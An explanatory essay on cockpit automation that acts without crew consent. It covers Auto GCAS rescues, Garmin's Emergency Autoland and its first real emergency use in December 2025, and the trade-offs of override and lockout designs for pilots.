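By the early 2020s, Auto GCAS's developers credited it with saving at least ten pilots. In 2016, for example, a student pilot passed out during training over Arizona, and the system pulled the F-16 out of its dive. These cases are strong evidence that the system saves lives, because an unconscious pilot in a steep dive would almost certainly have died without it.

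To judge how reliable the system is, we would need to count not only its saves but also the crashes it should have prevented, the unnecessary recoveries, and the occasions when a pilot wrongly overrode it. Ten rescues and one failure would be a very different record from ten rescues and 20 failures. The system's success in avoiding terrain is also little evidence that automation can choose a runway well, since climbing is nearly always the right response to an imminent collision with the ground.

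### Emergency Autoland: choosing an airport as well

Garmin's Emergency Autoland is much closer to an emergency planner, because it chooses where to land and then lands there. The 1999 crash of a Learjet in South Dakota, which killed the golfer Payne Stewart and five others, inspired its development. The aircraft had lost cabin pressure, and the pilots had not responded to controllers for nearly four hours, according to The Air Current, an aviation news service.

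A pilot or passenger can activate Autoland with a button. It can also activate itself if it detects no interaction from the pilot, or after sustained use of Garmin's Emergency Descent Mode, which automatically descends the aircraft when cabin pressure falls. Autoland first keeps the wings level and holds the aircraft's speed, or climbs if terrain is near, while it chooses an airport based on runway dimensions, wind, precipitation and other factors.

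Autoland then flies a route that avoids terrain and bad weather, updates air traffic control on its actions, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines. It doesn't show the pilot a ranked list and wait for a choice. The system is now available on more than 15 aircraft models, including two twin-engine jets certified in 2026 (Walsh, 2026, *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*).

Garmin and the FAA based the safety case for Autoland on the assumption that the pilots were incapacitated. Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that a flight has little chance of ending well if it loses its crew. Garmin could therefore certify Autoland to a lower standard of reliability than the automatic landing systems on airliners.

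Invented figures can illustrate why it matters whether a pilot is conscious. Suppose 95 percent of flights without a conscious pilot end in a crash, but only 2 percent would crash under Autoland. Autoland should then act without consent. But if a conscious crew would crash only 0.5 percent of the time in the same emergency, leaving Autoland in control would make a crash four times as likely, so Autoland should give up control.

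### The first emergency use

On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air B200 lost cabin pressure as it climbed through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The two pilots, the only people on board, put on oxygen masks. Emergency Descent Mode and Autoland engaged automatically, and Autoland landed the aircraft safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. Garmin told FlightGlobal that this was the first time Autoland had handled a real emergency from start to finish.

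Autoland announced a "pilot incapacitation" over the radio, but both pilots were conscious. The aircraft's operator, Buffalo River Aviation, later said the pilots had chosen to leave the system engaged. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) quotes the operator's explanation that the aircraft was in cloud and icing conditions over mountains, that the pilots didn't know why it had lost pressure, and that the emergency systems worked on an "all-or-nothing" basis.

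The triggers for Autoland are indirect signs of incapacitation. Inagaki uses the term "critical-event strategy" for a rule that starts automation after a particular event. He considers such rules easy to build but warns that they may only partly reflect the operator's condition. Low cabin pressure can make a crew unconscious, but a crew wearing oxygen masks may still be able to fly.

Once Autoland was active, the pilots had far more time to consider a veto than a fighter pilot has in the last two seconds of a dive. In one recorded broadcast, Autoland predicted a landing in 19 minutes, which was long enough for the pilots to compare the chosen airport with other information. Whether they did so isn't public. The operator says only that they monitored the system's performance and were ready to take manual control if it malfunctioned.

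Their veto was also all or nothing. Another pilot recorded a crew member saying that they could talk only on the emergency frequency, and someone else replied that they would have to cancel Autoland to change it. A crew that accepted the airport but wanted to use the tower's frequency would have had to give up the automatic flight. The controller treated the aircraft as if it had no working radio and cleared it to land on any runway.

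The pilots may not have known enough to recognise every situation in which they should override Autoland. According to The Air Current, Autoland can't perform a go-around (abandoning a landing and climbing away to try again), and the flight manual supplement doesn't mention this limitation. If a vehicle had entered the runway shortly before touchdown, a crew that expected Autoland to climb away might have waited too long to take over.

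The pilots could probably have taken back control. The radio exchange implies that they could cancel Autoland, and Garmin designed its passenger instructions to keep people's hands away from the button that disconnects the autopilot. But the claim that they were prepared to do so comes from their employer. In its first statement, quoted by Good Morning America (2025), the FAA said that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control and that an emergency landing system had activated. The FAA is investigating, and AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* reports that the NTSB opened an investigation too. Neither agency appears to have published a finding on whether the crew could have resumed control safely.

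The safe landing doesn't show whether leaving Autoland engaged was the better decision. The pilots might have landed just as safely by hand, or they might have made a mistake in the icing and cloud. The event shows that a conscious crew can end up supervising a system designed to act for an unconscious one. Garmin could, for example, design Autoland to ask the pilots to confirm that they are awake, and then give them back the radio while it continued to fly. They could then correct what it had told controllers without having to fly the aircraft.

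### Should a pilot ever be unable to cancel?

The pilot can override Auto GCAS and Autoland, so they offer little protection against a pilot who wants to crash. An opinion article in Mint raised this problem after a co-pilot attacked the captain on a FlyDubai flight from Dubai to Tel Aviv. Boeing patented an "uninterruptible" autopilot in 2006, but nobody has put it into service. It would have locked out the people on board and given control to a pilot on the ground through an encrypted satellite link.

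A system that can lock out the crew would need an extremely low rate of false activations. If a pilot tried to crash one flight in ten million, and the system wrongly locked out the crew on one flight in a million, it would take control from ten innocent crews for every dangerous pilot it stopped. A hacker or a software fault could also trigger it, and the crew would have no way to regain control.
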